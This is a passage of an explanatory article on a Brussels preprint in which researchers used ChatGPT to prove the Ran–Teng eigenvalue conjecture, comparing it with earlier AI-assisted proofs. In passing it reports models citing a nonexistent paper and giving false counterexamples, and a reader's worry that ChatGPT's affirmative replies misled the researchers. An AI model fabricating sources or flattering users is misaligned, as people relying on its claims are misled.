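Apart from the preprint, the researchers' only known public comments on the proof are a few sentences from Verbeken, Ginis and Algaba in VUB's press release. Searches in Dutch, French and English found no separate interview with any of the five authors, no forum thread about the proof and no comment on it from an outside mathematician. The searches were not exhaustive, and none was for Ran or Teng alone, so either of them may have responded somewhere.

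Before the proof, Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken wrote an opinion piece for the newspaper *De Standaard* about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that academics around the world had written to defeat the language models of the day. They argued that such a test was necessary because models already had almost perfect scores on nearly all the others. The piece shows that three of the proof's five authors were already impressed by language models, so the enthusiasm in the press release need not have come from the press office.

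The other is an interview with Ann Dooms, a VUB mathematician who did not work on the preprint. VUB published the interview ahead of the 2026–27 academic year. In it, Dooms talks about AI and mathematics in general and never mentions the Brussels proof.

Most of the criticism therefore comes from the readers' comments under SciTechDaily's article. The comments are short, and a few digress to *Star Trek* and the digits of pi. None mentions matrices or eigenvalues, but neither does the article. They still raise several objections that no journalist seems to have put to the researchers.

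### ChatGPT solved it

Most of the headlines use this reading, and there is a better case for it than the one they give. Mathematicians usually credit a theorem to whoever found the way to prove it. A referee who finds a gap in the argument, even a serious one, does not normally become an author.

In the preprint, Verbeken and colleagues write that ChatGPT supplied "a viable global architecture early". The plan was to turn the eigenvalue equation into a question about angles, then find the most extreme arrangement of those angles. The "main human work", they say, was finding and meeting the conditions each step needed to be valid, which is roughly what a very thorough referee does, with repairs added.

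The way the project began also supports this view. The researchers were casually trying out ChatGPT on problems from their own field, with no plan to prove the conjecture, and started keeping proper records only when its approach looked as though it might work. When one SciTechDaily reader mocked the idea that ChatGPT had worked alone, another replied that without it the proof "wouldn't have happened". This is quite plausible as a claim about these five researchers at that time. The conjecture had been in print since 2024, and three of them had already published on a closely related question.

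Verbeken's comment in VUB's release is enthusiastic. He had long suspected that ChatGPT could "help me prove unsolved mathematical problems", and he was still surprised "at how efficiently that worked out". His surprise is some evidence of that efficiency, because he knows the field and already expected the model to be useful. But he doesn't say how long the work took or what he is comparing it with, and by saying "help me" he still describes ChatGPT as an assistant.

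The researchers gave ChatGPT the theorem to prove and steered it towards the method from 1946, which is an obvious objection to crediting it with the proof. Someone who does credit ChatGPT could answer that supervisors often do the same for doctoral students. A supervisor picks a suitable problem and suggests a method, and if the student then finds the proof, people call it the student's theorem.

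### They solved it together

A student whose draft contains serious mistakes has not yet proved the theorem, however good the plan is. This is the main reason for sharing the credit, and the researchers took a similar position in the preprint. They wrote in their statement of contributions that Verbeken "co-constructed the proof with the assistance of" two versions of ChatGPT. The phrase is slightly odd because "co-constructed" suggests a partner and "assistance" suggests a helper. One SciTechDaily reader took much the same view, writing that ChatGPT "did not independently solve it, but played a major assisting role".

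Proposing a strategy for a proof is a different task from making sure every step is valid. Verbeken and colleagues report that in early drafts, ChatGPT sometimes squared both sides of an inequality without first checking their signs. Squaring is safe if neither side is negative, but otherwise it can turn a true inequality into a false one. For example, −3 is less than 2, but 9 is not less than 4. Nobody would notice this mistake from the overall plan, and the plan might well still work, but a proof with such a step is incomplete at best and may be wrong.

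In VUB's release, Algaba says that people can now formulate "candidate proofs" much faster, but "the bottleneck then becomes human verification". What ChatGPT produces quickly may or may not turn out to be a proof. In the preprint, the researchers call the bottleneck "narrow but expensive", meaning that most of the time went into a few difficult steps. Anyone who assigns credit by the main ideas will therefore give ChatGPT a larger share than someone who assigns it by hours of work.

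"Together" describes the work better than "ChatGPT proposed and people checked" does, because ChatGPT and the researchers each did some of both jobs. ChatGPT did some of the checking when the researchers pasted drafts into fresh chat sessions and asked for a list of gaps, an exercise called a referee pass. Some of the gaps it reported were real. After the researchers repaired the major ones, further requests produced mostly complaints about style and the occasional false alarm. The researchers had also done some of the proposing when they worked out exactly which theorem to aim for.

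Algaba also expects the division of labor to change. Checking takes time, he says, "but language models will help us there too." In the preprint, he and his co-authors recommend more conventional tools for the slowest work, which was largely long algebraic expansions and checks on inequalities. A language model would propose repairs, and computer algebra systems and programs for certifying inequalities would test them. The case for shared credit rests on who did what in this project, so it would hold even if either approach left people with less checking to do.

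Later papers from the same group describe AI's part in different ways. *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior* (2026), which Ginis's research grants helped to fund, states that the manuscript was "developed through collaboration between the authors and AI tools". The idea in its title also came from discussions with such tools. (A Toeplitz matrix is constant along each diagonal.) For their paper on rings of any size, Verbeken and Ginis describe a more modest role, in which ChatGPT helped to organise and explain the proof, prepare the text and the plotting code, and rewrite. This suggests that "collaboration" is not just the group's standard phrase for having used ChatGPT.

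A different proof, from April 2026, provides a parallel. Liam Price, an amateur with no training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve one of the problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The raw output was "actually quite poor", according to a comment quoted in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, and an expert had to sift through it. Price could hardly have steered ChatGPT as the Brussels researchers did, but someone with training still had to turn the output into a usable proof.

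### Little of note happened

Several of SciTechDaily's readers thought that the article made too much of the result. One wrote that ChatGPT had been "reconstructing proof structure" from proofs in its training data, guided by people who could have managed without it, and concluded, "Nothing revolutionary happened here." Another quoted the line about seven chat sessions and four versions and asked how this could be "solving on its own". A third said the article made it sound as if ChatGPT had found the first odd perfect number. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is, and mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd one exists.) Another reader, mentioned earlier, complained that the article never said what the proof was about.

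Some of these objections are stronger than others. The number of sessions proves little, since a session can contain two messages or two hundred, and some of the seven existed so that ChatGPT could look at a draft afresh. The relevant evidence is what the researchers typed. Even if the objection held, it would undermine only the phrase "on its own", not the importance of the result. The complaint about the missing theorem is a fair criticism of the journalism, but not of the proof.

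The claim that the researchers could have proved the conjecture without ChatGPT is a guess, and the article contained nothing to help a reader make it. The claim that they wouldn't have proved it without ChatGPT is also a guess, because nobody can observe what the five would have done. Both guesses could be right, since people who are able to prove a minor conjecture may never get round to trying. In that case, ChatGPT reduced the work enough to make a feasible proof worth attempting. That would matter a good deal to working mathematicians, but most people wouldn't take "ChatGPT solves unproven problem" to mean that.

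The sceptics could have found better arguments in the preprint. Verbeken and colleagues concede that the proof follows a classical template, and they list what made their success possible. They could state the exact theorem they wanted, they already knew one edge of the region and had a conjectured formula for the other, and they had a method that had worked on similar problems. "We do not test problems lacking such structure", they write. On this evidence ChatGPT can help an expert finish a problem that others have already prepared well, which is useful but falls far short of the headlines.

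Dooms draws a similar distinction in her interview with VUB. She says AI is "very good at combining what already exists", whereas a mathematician can notice that the existing structures don't suit a problem and ask what new structure it needs. Price's proof complicates the argument for both sides. According to Nature, it used a strategy that surprised specialists, so ChatGPT can do more than follow the expected route, but the Brussels proof looks rather ordinary by comparison.

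A defender of the result could reply that most published mathematics adapts known methods to new problems, and nobody dismisses such work when a person does it. The theorem has also led to further work by Verbeken and Ginis, who call it the "motivating special case" of their result for rings of any size.

In the most thoughtful of the sceptical comments on SciTechDaily, a reader grants that the proof suggests there is more to these systems than their critics allow, but is reminded of a scene in Plato in which an unschooled boy arrives at a piece of geometry by answering Socrates' questions. The reader argues that the right questions can lead a naive person to almost any conclusion, and that the same goes for an AI. The comparison fits in that the researchers knew which statement they wanted to prove and had a method in mind. But Socrates already knows the answer and why it is correct, whereas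 the researchers had no proof of their own to lead ChatGPT towards.

### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the argument is over what "solved" means. The three readings are compatible, since ChatGPT may have supplied the plan, the complete proof may have been joint work, and the theorem may still be a small one. Three disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word in the same way.

One reading is that the proof was a first. Roya News and Adrien presented it that way, but the researchers did not claim this in the preprint. None of the sceptical readers disputed the claim, though it was a natural one to challenge. A small theorem can still be an important event if it is the first of its kind, but if other people had already done the same with ChatGPT, it would be harder to explain why this proof deserved headlines in several countries.

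Another reading concerns autonomy. People who credit ChatGPT with the solution must assume that it largely devised the plan itself, even though the researchers had named the target and pointed to a method. They must also assume that the mistakes in the drafts were the kind a referee might catch. If the researchers had to rescue the argument at several points, the comparison with a supervised student looks too generous.

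The last reading is about whether the proof is correct and original. One SciTechDaily reader wondered whether ChatGPT's "overly affirmative responses" had merely convinced the researchers that it had solved the problem. If so, there would be no solution to credit to anyone. Even if the proof is correct, it is still unsettled whether adapting a 1946 method to a new family of matrices is original mathematics, as VUB described it, or a reconstruction of old proofs, as the sceptics saw it.

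## Whether it was the first time

Mathematicians had been using ChatGPT to solve open problems (questions that specialists know about and nobody has answered) for at least four months when the Brussels researchers posted their preprint on 21 February 2026. SciTechDaily's headline was therefore wrong on its plainest reading. But "the first time" can also refer to how people did the work. The proof might still have been the first that ChatGPT found with little human help, the first that anyone obtained with a consumer model, or the first to come with a published record of the chats, and no single earlier case rules out all three.

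### October to December 2025

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov introduced a fast way to find the lowest point of a function, by moving downhill and keeping some momentum from one step to the next. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, mathematicians knew that the height quickly approaches the minimum, but they didn't know whether the position always settles at one point. If the bottom of the bowl is flat, the method could in principle keep drifting across it forever.

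Jang and Ryu proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025) that the position does settle. They used GPT-5 Pro, a version of ChatGPT then available to the public, and announced the result on X between 21 and 24 October. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent about twelve hours on the problem over three days, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025).

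About 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong. The two mathematicians discarded these and asked ChatGPT to develop the ideas worth keeping. The idea that worked was to suppose that the path keeps coming back to two different lowest points, write down a kind of energy measured from each, and subtract one from the other. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains can only be true if the two points are the same.

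OpenAI gives ChatGPT less credit than the mathematicians Jang and Ryu do. They write that it produced the final argument, whereas OpenAI reports that it suggested several key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof.

Three other researchers saw the first post on X and independently proved that Nesterov's method converges, which is good evidence for the main theorem. Jang and Ryu had checked a side result less carefully, and they later found an error that invalidated it completely.

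This case refutes the plain reading of the headline and shows that someone had already solved an open problem with a consumer model. It doesn't show that ChatGPT could do so with little help, because Ryu and Jang steered it heavily.

*Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2*, which OpenAI published on 11 December 2025, described the next case, an open problem in statistics. It concerned measurements that follow a bell curve with a known average but an unknown spread. The question was whether every extra measurement reduces the expected error when a statistician estimates the spread by the standard method. Nobody had proved that it does, although it seems obvious, and researchers had found other simple situations in which more data makes the results worse.

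Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, give the proof and an exact formula for the error. With one or two measurements, the expected error is infinite. It is about 0.82 with three, 0.36 with four and 0.07 with ten, and it never goes back up. (These figures are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

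Sellke and Yin gave the model no proof strategy or intermediate steps. They asked it to solve the problem, asked follow-up questions, such as whether the result held in higher dimensions, then checked the proofs and wrote the introduction. They found only one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality that didn't affect anything else. According to OpenAI, outside experts also checked the proof.

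An unreleased OpenAI prototype with more time to think found the proof first. Sellke and Yin then gave the same question to GPT-5.2 Pro, which subscribers could use, without showing it the answer, and it succeeded on the first attempt. OpenAI's announcement said that the researchers had put the problem directly to GPT-5.2 Pro and did not mention the prototype. A consumer model did therefore solve the problem with hardly any help, ten weeks before the Brussels preprint, although OpenAI already knew that a closely related model could do it.

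*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) appeared less than a week after OpenAI's announcement. It concerns certain numbers that describe families of curves. Each number depends on a list of whole numbers with a fixed total, and Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, wanted to know which list gives the largest result. In one of the simplest cases, the list has six entries that add up to 3. The list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, while 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1, which suggests that the result is largest when the total is spread as evenly as possible.

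Schmitt submitted this conjecture to a benchmark of research-level problems, where GPT-5 proved it without human intervention. In other attempts, some models gave incorrect counterexamples, and at least one cited a paper that doesn't exist. Schmitt corrected a formula in GPT-5's side remarks and later used other models to write part of the argument in Lean, so that a computer could check it line by line.

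Schmitt's conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, so even a headline that claimed a first only for geometry problems would have been wrong. Defenders of such a headline could still point out that the benchmark ran GPT-5 with mathematical software attached, which isn't quite the same as using ChatGPT.

Also in late 2025, Liam Price, the amateur whose later proof is discussed above, and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving randomly chosen Erdős problems to a free version of ChatGPT. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* credits them with starting the craze for this, and an AI researcher gave each of them a paid subscription to encourage them. The article doesn't mention which problems, if any, the free version solved. But people were already trying consumer models on open problems before February.

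### The Erdős problems of January 2026

A public website lists 1,179 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, keeps a page on AI contributions to them. By early February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of the problems into the "solved" column in four months, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. In most cases the tools had only found an already published solution. In at least two, a language model had produced an original proof with little human input. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives 4 January as the date of the first autonomous solution that Tao confirmed.

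Problem 728 shows how hard it can be to decide whether such a solution counts. Tao saw it as evidence that the tools had improved in recent months. But Erdős had stated the problem badly, and mathematicians had worked out what he probably meant only a few months earlier, leaving little time for anyone to write about it. The mathematician Carl Pomerance then showed that the methods in one of his earlier papers also solve it. Tao still considered the AI's solution the first to address the problem explicitly.

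Elsewhere Tao treats this as a matter of degree, according to *FrontierMath Erdos*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI. At one extreme, the solution is already in the literature and a model reproduces it from its training data. The Brussels proof is far from that extreme because nobody had published a proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture, but it relied on a published method.

Problem 281, in number theory, was a clearer success. Neel Somani solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. However, the problem turned out to be connected to an obscure theorem printed only in a 1966 textbook. Tao judged the AI's proof "rather different" from the earlier ones, The Decoder reports. He was also impressed that it avoided subtle errors with limits that earlier models would almost certainly have made.

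Two less famous cases are closer to the Brussels proof because of the model involved. On 23 January, the Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest (2026) reported that ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and 5.2 Pro had completely solved problems 205 and 652. Nobody had found even a partial solution to either in the literature. The institute doesn't specify which version solved which problem. The Brussels researchers used 5.2 Thinking, and their preprint came out four weeks after the institute's report.

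Tao has warned against reading too much into these results. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* quotes him as saying that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many of the easier ones had never received serious attention, and a problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody tried it. The same caution applies to the Ran–Teng conjecture, since there is no sign that many people had worked on it.

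### The narrower claim

The table compares the Brussels proof with the three earlier papers whose authors describe their work in most detail.

| | Human part in the proof | Model | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method, October 2025 | Discarding wrong arguments, choosing and developing ideas | GPT-5 Pro, open to the public | One chat, from a later rerun |
| Bell-curve problem, December 2025 | Follow-up questions and checking | A prototype, then the public GPT-5.2 Pro | The follow-up prompts |
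| Schmitt's conjecture, December 2025 | None until the checking | GPT-5, in a benchmark | Chats for other parts of the paper |
| Ran–Teng conjecture, February 2026 | Setting the target, suggesting a method, finding and repairing gaps | ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), on a subscription | Seven chats, two of them reruns |

The claim that the Brussels proof was the first with little human help looks weakest, since two of the three earlier cases needed less. The claim that it was the first to use a consumer model also fails. It could still be a first only in the sense given in the last column.

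Verbeken and colleagues describe their contribution as a "subscription-level, conversation-auditable account", by which they mean that readers can follow the chats and see how the proof changed. Their introduction cites earlier work on the Erdős problems with Google's Gemini and a collection of research experiments with GPT-5.

In October, Ryu and Jang had largely answered the researchers' question about consumer models. The preprint has 72 references but doesn't cite their paper, Schmitt's, or Sellke and Yin's. Citing these papers would have made it easier for a press officer or journalist to see what was new.

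The Brussels preprint may not have been the first to publish a chat record either. Jang and Ryu print a complete conversation, and link to it, in which GPT-5 Pro proves a simplified version of their theorem, with smooth motion in place of separate steps, from a single prompt. Another mathematician wrote the prompt after the announcement and included a mild hint about comparing two possible end points. It took three tries to get a correct proof. The conversation is useful evidence of what the model could do, but it doesn't show how Jang and Ryu found their own proof, a process they call "very nonlinear, interactive, and messy". They added the conversation in a revision, and it is unclear whether that came before the Brussels preprint.

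Schmitt's paper is earlier. It marks passages as written by a human or an AI and links to chats with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, including one in which Gemini proved the companion result about the smallest value. Schmitt paid for ordinary subscriptions, including ChatGPT and Gemini at $20 a month each. But the main new proof came from the benchmark and isn't in the paper's list of shared chats.

The Brussels researchers may have been the first to publish the chats in which a consumer model and its users drafted, criticised and repaired a proof of an open conjecture over several sessions. None of the earlier cases described here is quite the same, but nobody seems to have searched systematically. Schmitt alone lists eight papers from 2025 in which researchers used language models to study mathematical questions, plus two "pioneering" ones, the older from 2024.

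The record also lacks the researchers' earliest chats, with ChatGPT-5.1, which they didn't keep. They later reran those prompts with 5.2. They are open about this, but readers can't inspect the work quite "end-to-end", as the researchers put it.

VUB's phrase "one of the first" is easier to defend than the headline based on it, because four months after Ryu's result a university lab could reasonably still count itself among the early ones. "Independently" is the weaker part of VUB's sentence, since it depends on how much ChatGPT did by itself.

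### Later results

Price's proof came less than a month after Roya News' report and took a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The 60-year-old problem is about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and specialists had tried hard to solve it. Tao told Scientific American that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". ChatGPT started instead with a formula well known in neighbouring areas.

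On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture that really was about geometry. The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points can be placed anywhere on a sheet of paper. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős proposed a cleverly spaced grid for large numbers of points and guessed that no arrangement could do much better. The model found a better one by building a lattice in a higher dimension and flattening it onto the page.

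Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians whom OpenAI asked to comment on its proof, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to its standard. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls it the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if humans had done it alone. OpenAI had used an internal model, so the proof was not a first for consumer models. The outside experts who checked it saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so the Brussels researchers had been more open in this respect.

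In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was just releasing to the public, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them, provided that no part of the network is connected to the rest by only one line. For example, a tetrahedron has six edges, and if each of its four triangular faces counts as a loop, every edge belongs to two of them.

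Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI also published the prompt. Most of it was meant to keep the model trying. The model had to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents and spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up. It isn't clear whether an ordinary subscriber could have run this. Still, this case is much closer than the Brussels proof to the scenario SciTechDaily's headline suggested, in which ChatGPT is given a well-known problem and returns a proof.

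More results followed within weeks. On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in three dimensions, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with the discovery. *FrontierMath Erdos* notes that OpenAI released results on ten more problems on 1 August. Anyone who found the Brussels story through a search engine that summer would have read that it was a "first", although earlier results went back at least four months and several much bigger ones came after it.

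### Why there are so many firsts

Claims about Schmitt's result changed in wording much as those about the Brussels proof did. The paper cites Jang and Ryu as part of a growing literature and doesn't present GPT-5's proof as the first of its kind. In The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, however, Schmitt reports on X that GPT-5 has independently solved an open problem "for the first time". That may be true of GPT-5 in particular, but OpenAI had already announced the bell-curve proof. This time the headline was more careful than the article because it included the word "allegedly".

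Schmitt had warned in the paper that results obtained with AI attract readers from far outside the specialty, which gives both the mathematician and the company behind the model a reason to overstate the results' importance. Schmitt recommends that authors explain prominently how much a result matters, and the paper's first page describes its theorem as a "neat little result" on the borderline of what is worth publishing. VUB's press release contains no similar statement.

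It is also easy to find some way in which a given result was the first. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in less than a year, and each version could have its own first proof. So could each branch of mathematics, each type of subscription and each degree of human help. A carefully worded claim of this kind may well be true, but headline writers tend to cut the conditions that make it true.

Reporters also hear little about the attempts that fail. Tao has pointed out that successes go viral while hardly anybody publishes negative results. According to The Decoder, a database of attempts on the Erdős problems shows a success rate of only one or two percent. Someone who sees one success and has no list of other attempts can easily take it for the only one. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American in February that every individual result had been "vastly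 overhyped by certain corners of the Internet".

Three months later, Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quoted Litt as calling the unit-distance result the first one produced autonomously by an AI "that I find exciting in itself". Unlike SciTechDaily's claim, his cannot be disproved by earlier examples, because it is about what he finds exciting.

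## How much ChatGPT did by itself

ChatGPT worked out how to apply a known method to the conjecture and produced much of the argument, but it did not solve the problem independently in the usual sense. The researchers had told it what to prove and which method to try, and somebody had to find and close the gaps in its drafts. The published chats and drafts show roughly who supplied each part of the proof, except at the very beginning, where the most interesting chats are missing.

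### What the researchers supplied

The researchers chose the problem, gave ChatGPT Ran and Teng's paper, and wrote out the theorem they wanted proved. They also pointed it to Dmitriev and Dynkin's 1946 method for finding the eigenvalue regions of small row-stochastic matrices.

Having the theorem in advance helped ChatGPT more than it may seem. Conjecture 20 gives a formula for the unknown edge of the region, so ChatGPT had an answer to work towards. The theorem in the first draft already includes the families of matrices on both edges. Only one state delays the process on the curve, and all four staying probabilities are equal on the slanted side. These descriptions gave a good idea of where to find the extreme cases.

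### Turning the equation into angles

In the eigenvalue equation given earlier, four fractions multiply to 1. Clearing the denominators shows that the product of the four differences between λ and the staying probabilities equals the product of the four probabilities of moving on.

Each factor on the left-hand side is an arrow in the plane. For example, λ − α is the arrow from the point α on the horizontal axis to the point λ. Multiplying complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. The right-hand side is a positive number, so the angles of the four arrows must add up to a whole number of full turns. If λ is above the axis, every angle is strictly between 0° and 180°, so the sum is strictly between 0° and 720° and must be 360°.

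The arrow from 0 has the smallest possible angle, m, and the angle grows as the starting point moves to the right. At 1 it would reach an angle M, but staying probabilities are always below 1, so every angle is at least m and less than M. Four angles that add up to 360° average 90°, so m is at most 90° and M is more than 90°. Therefore λ is not to the left of 0 but is to the left of 1, which proves the theorem's first condition.

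The lengths have to match as well. Dividing each arrow's length by its 1 − α and taking the logarithm gives four numbers, and the lengths match when these add up to 0. ChatGPT planned to fix λ, vary the four angles without changing their sum, and find the smallest and largest totals. The total varies continuously, so it takes every value in between. The number λ is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when 0 is one of the values the total takes.

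The logarithm is a strictly convex function of the angle (its graph curves upward), so moving two angles further apart while keeping their sum the same always raises the total. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, the total is smallest when all four angles are 90°. An arrow that points straight up starts directly below λ, at a, and has length b. The smallest total is therefore 4 log(b/(1 − a)), which is at most 0 exactly when a + b ≤ 1. This is the theorem's second condition, and the extreme case is a matrix with four equal staying probabilities, as expected.

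### Where the curve comes from

Finding the largest total requires Karamata's inequality, which compares two lists of numbers with the same sum. One list majorizes the other if its largest number is at least as large as the other's, the sum of its two largest numbers is at least as large, and so on. A convex function's total over the first list is then at least as large as its total over the second. Here the most uneven list has three angles equal to the minimum, m, and a fourth equal to the remainder, U = 360° − 3m. Three arrows at the minimum angle all start at 0, so three of the four states never delay the process. The resulting matrices are the ones Ran and Teng had already found on the curve.

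This only works if U is less than M. Otherwise the fourth angle can move closer and closer to M, where its logarithm grows without limit, and there is no largest total. The researchers call the case in which U is less than M the tight regime. In that case the largest total is log(|λ|⁶/N), where |λ| is the distance from 0 to λ and

N(a, b) = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b²

For 0 to be within reach, |λ|⁶ must be at least N. That is a correct condition, but it doesn't look like Ran and Teng's. An identity that appears in all four drafts connects the two:

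|λ|⁶ − N(a, b) = |λ − 1|² G(a, b)

Since |λ − 1|² is positive for every nonreal λ, the left-hand side is nonnegative exactly when G ≥ 0, which is the theorem's third condition. The extra factor appears because 1 is an eigenvalue of all these matrices. If only the first state delays the process, solving the eigenvalue equation for that state's staying probability gives α = (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1), where the numerator and denominator both contain the factor λ − 1. The researchers use the identity again here to show that α is real only when λ is on the curve.

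The point i/2, which the theorem excludes, is an example. Its smallest angle is m = 90°. Four angles of at least 90° add up to 360° only if each is exactly 90°, so the angles are fixed. The total is 4 log(1/2), which is not 0, so i/2 is not an eigenvalue. The identity also holds at this point, since |λ|⁶ − N = 1/64 − 1/4 and |λ − 1|²G = 5/4 × (−3/16) both equal −15/64.

Lemma 4 completes this part of the proof by showing that every point with G ≤ 0 belongs to the tight regime. Without it, the totals for a point in the excluded sliver would have no upper limit, so the point might still be an eigenvalue. The proof of the lemma is elementary but laborious. It treats G as a quadratic in b², shows that G ≤ 0 only if a < 1/6, and then compares angles through their tangents. The last step is an inequality, which holds because, after squaring, the larger side exceeds the smaller by 256a⁶.

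### How much of the plan came from 1946

In their May paper, Vagenende and colleagues describe Dmitriev and Dynkin's method as starting from the multiplied-out equation, switching to angles, and solving an optimisation problem with convexity and majorization. That description also fits ChatGPT's plan. Whoever pointed ChatGPT to the method therefore supplied a good part of the outline, and the known matrices on the two edges suggested where the extremes would be.

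That left ChatGPT to make the method work for matrices with forced zeros, which is a real contribution because an old method can easily fail on a new family. Verbeken and Ginis later gave an example of how this can happen. If a process can return to its starting point by either of two parallel routes with different waiting probabilities, the eigenvalue equation contains a sum of products. The angles then no longer give a single fixed total, so the argument doesn't carry over unchanged. With four states in a ring, there is only one way round, and the method works.

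ChatGPT did propose the plan, but saying so overstates its achievement. It would be more accurate to say that ChatGPT worked out the details of a plan whose general shape the researchers already knew.

### Seven chats and four drafts

The researchers published links to seven chats, which they describe in the preprint, and printed four drafts, A to D, in its appendix.

| Transcript | What it contains | Related draft |
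|---|---|---|
| 1 (rerun) | The setup prompt, a roadmap for the proof, and checks of the algebra with ChatGPT's Python tool | None named |
| 2 (rerun) | A "hypercritical" review, which finds a gap in the majorization step | None named |
| 3 | A referee pass on the first full attempt, with a list of gaps | A |
| 4 | The first essentially complete draft | C |
| 5 | A referee pass on Lemma 4, which also confirms the identity | None named |
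| 6 | A separate criticism in a fresh session, which confirms two earlier problems and a repair | None named |
| 7 | A rewrite in small numbered steps | D |

ChatGPT had a full attempt at the proof early on, and much of the remaining work went into finding out what was wrong with it. Four of the seven chats are mainly for checking. VUB describes the proof as the combined product of seven sessions and four versions, which could give the mistaken impression that ChatGPT progressed steadily to the answer.

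Drafts A and B are five pages each, C is six and D is thirteen, although the theorem hardly changes and the plan stays the same. B is nearly word for word the same as A. Most of the extra length in D comes from reasons and calculations that were missing from the earlier drafts.

### What was wrong with the drafts

The gap in the majorization step could have been fatal. Karamata's inequality applies only if the list U, m, m, m majorizes every other permitted list of angles, and without that nothing rules out the sliver. Drafts A, B and C state this without a full check. Draft D proves it in a few lines. For example, the largest angle can't be more than U, because the other three are each at least m. The missing claim was true and easy to prove, but the proof was incomplete without it.

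ChatGPT also made mistakes with arctangents. The arctangent function gives angles between −90° and 90°, so it gives the same angle for arrows that point in opposite directions. For λ = 1/2 + i/2, the arrow from 1 to λ points up and to the left at 135°, but the arctangent gives −45°, which is 180° too low. Verbeken and colleagues list such errors among the recurring failures in early drafts.

One of these errors remained after the early drafts. C introduces a formula for an arrow's angle that gives a value 180° too low whenever the arrow leans to the left. The formula is still in D and in the May paper. The error is harmless because the researchers use the formula only to show that the angle shrinks steadily as the starting point moves left, which is true. But ChatGPT missed it in its referee passes, and so did the people who checked the work.

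Lemma 2 covers the case in which the total has no upper limit. Its proof requires a permitted set of four angles with the fourth very close to M. Draft A divides the remainder equally among the other three and wrongly claims that each is at most (360° − M)/3. Each is slightly more than that, because the fourth angle is slightly less than M. For example, if M is 135° and the fourth angle is 130°, the others are about 76.7°, which is more than 75°. The proof only requires them to be below M, however, so the lemma can be repaired by adding the condition that the fourth angle is close enough to M to ensure this.

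The researchers say the repair was made in draft B, but B has the same proof of Lemma 2 as A, and the repair first appears in C. The explanation is wrong again in D. According to D, the three angles are below (360° − m)/3, and this is below M because M is more than 90° and m is more than 0°. Those conditions aren't enough, since if M is 100° and m is 10°, (360° − m)/3 is about 117°. The lemma is still correct because (360° − M)/3 is below M when M is more than 90°. A reader who noticed the problem could fix the explanation in one line.

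Lemma 4 took longer. Its errors are mostly omissions, including the unchecked squaring described earlier, where A compares 1 − 2a − 8a² with a square root and squares both without showing that the first expression isn't negative. D adds the check, showing that this expression is always more than 4/9 for the relevant values of a. In A, the lemma fills most of a page and ends with "One checks that". C, which the researchers call the first essentially complete draft, reduces it to one paragraph with even less detail. In D, it takes about two and a half pages, with every expansion written out.

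Lemma 4 was among the few difficult steps that took Verbeken and colleagues the longest, partly because they had to arrive at Ran and Teng's formula. In their later paper on rings of any size, Verbeken and Ginis find the region's edges from the angles and turn to the corresponding polynomial afterwards.

### Who found the errors

The researchers describe their process as a cycle of generating, refereeing and repairing. After a referee pass, they turn vague complaints into a list of specific things to prove, such as that an expression is positive before squaring it. They can then ask for repairs in several separate sessions and accept only those they can verify. They recommend keeping every version and rechecking later steps after each repair, because fixing one step can break another. For the final rewrite, they used a format proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1993, which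 divides a proof into small numbered steps and shows what each one depends on.

By the researchers' own account, ChatGPT searched for the proof, while people set the target, decided which conditions each step required, and judged when a step was complete. The division looks less clear in the chats, where ChatGPT flagged the gap in the majorization step, at least in the rerun. It also found the problem with Lemma 2 when the researchers gave it draft A to referee, and a separate session confirmed the problem.

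A list of possible errors is useful only to someone who can tell which are real. Some mistakes remained in D despite all the checking. The researchers still had to decide when to stop asking ChatGPT for referee reports.

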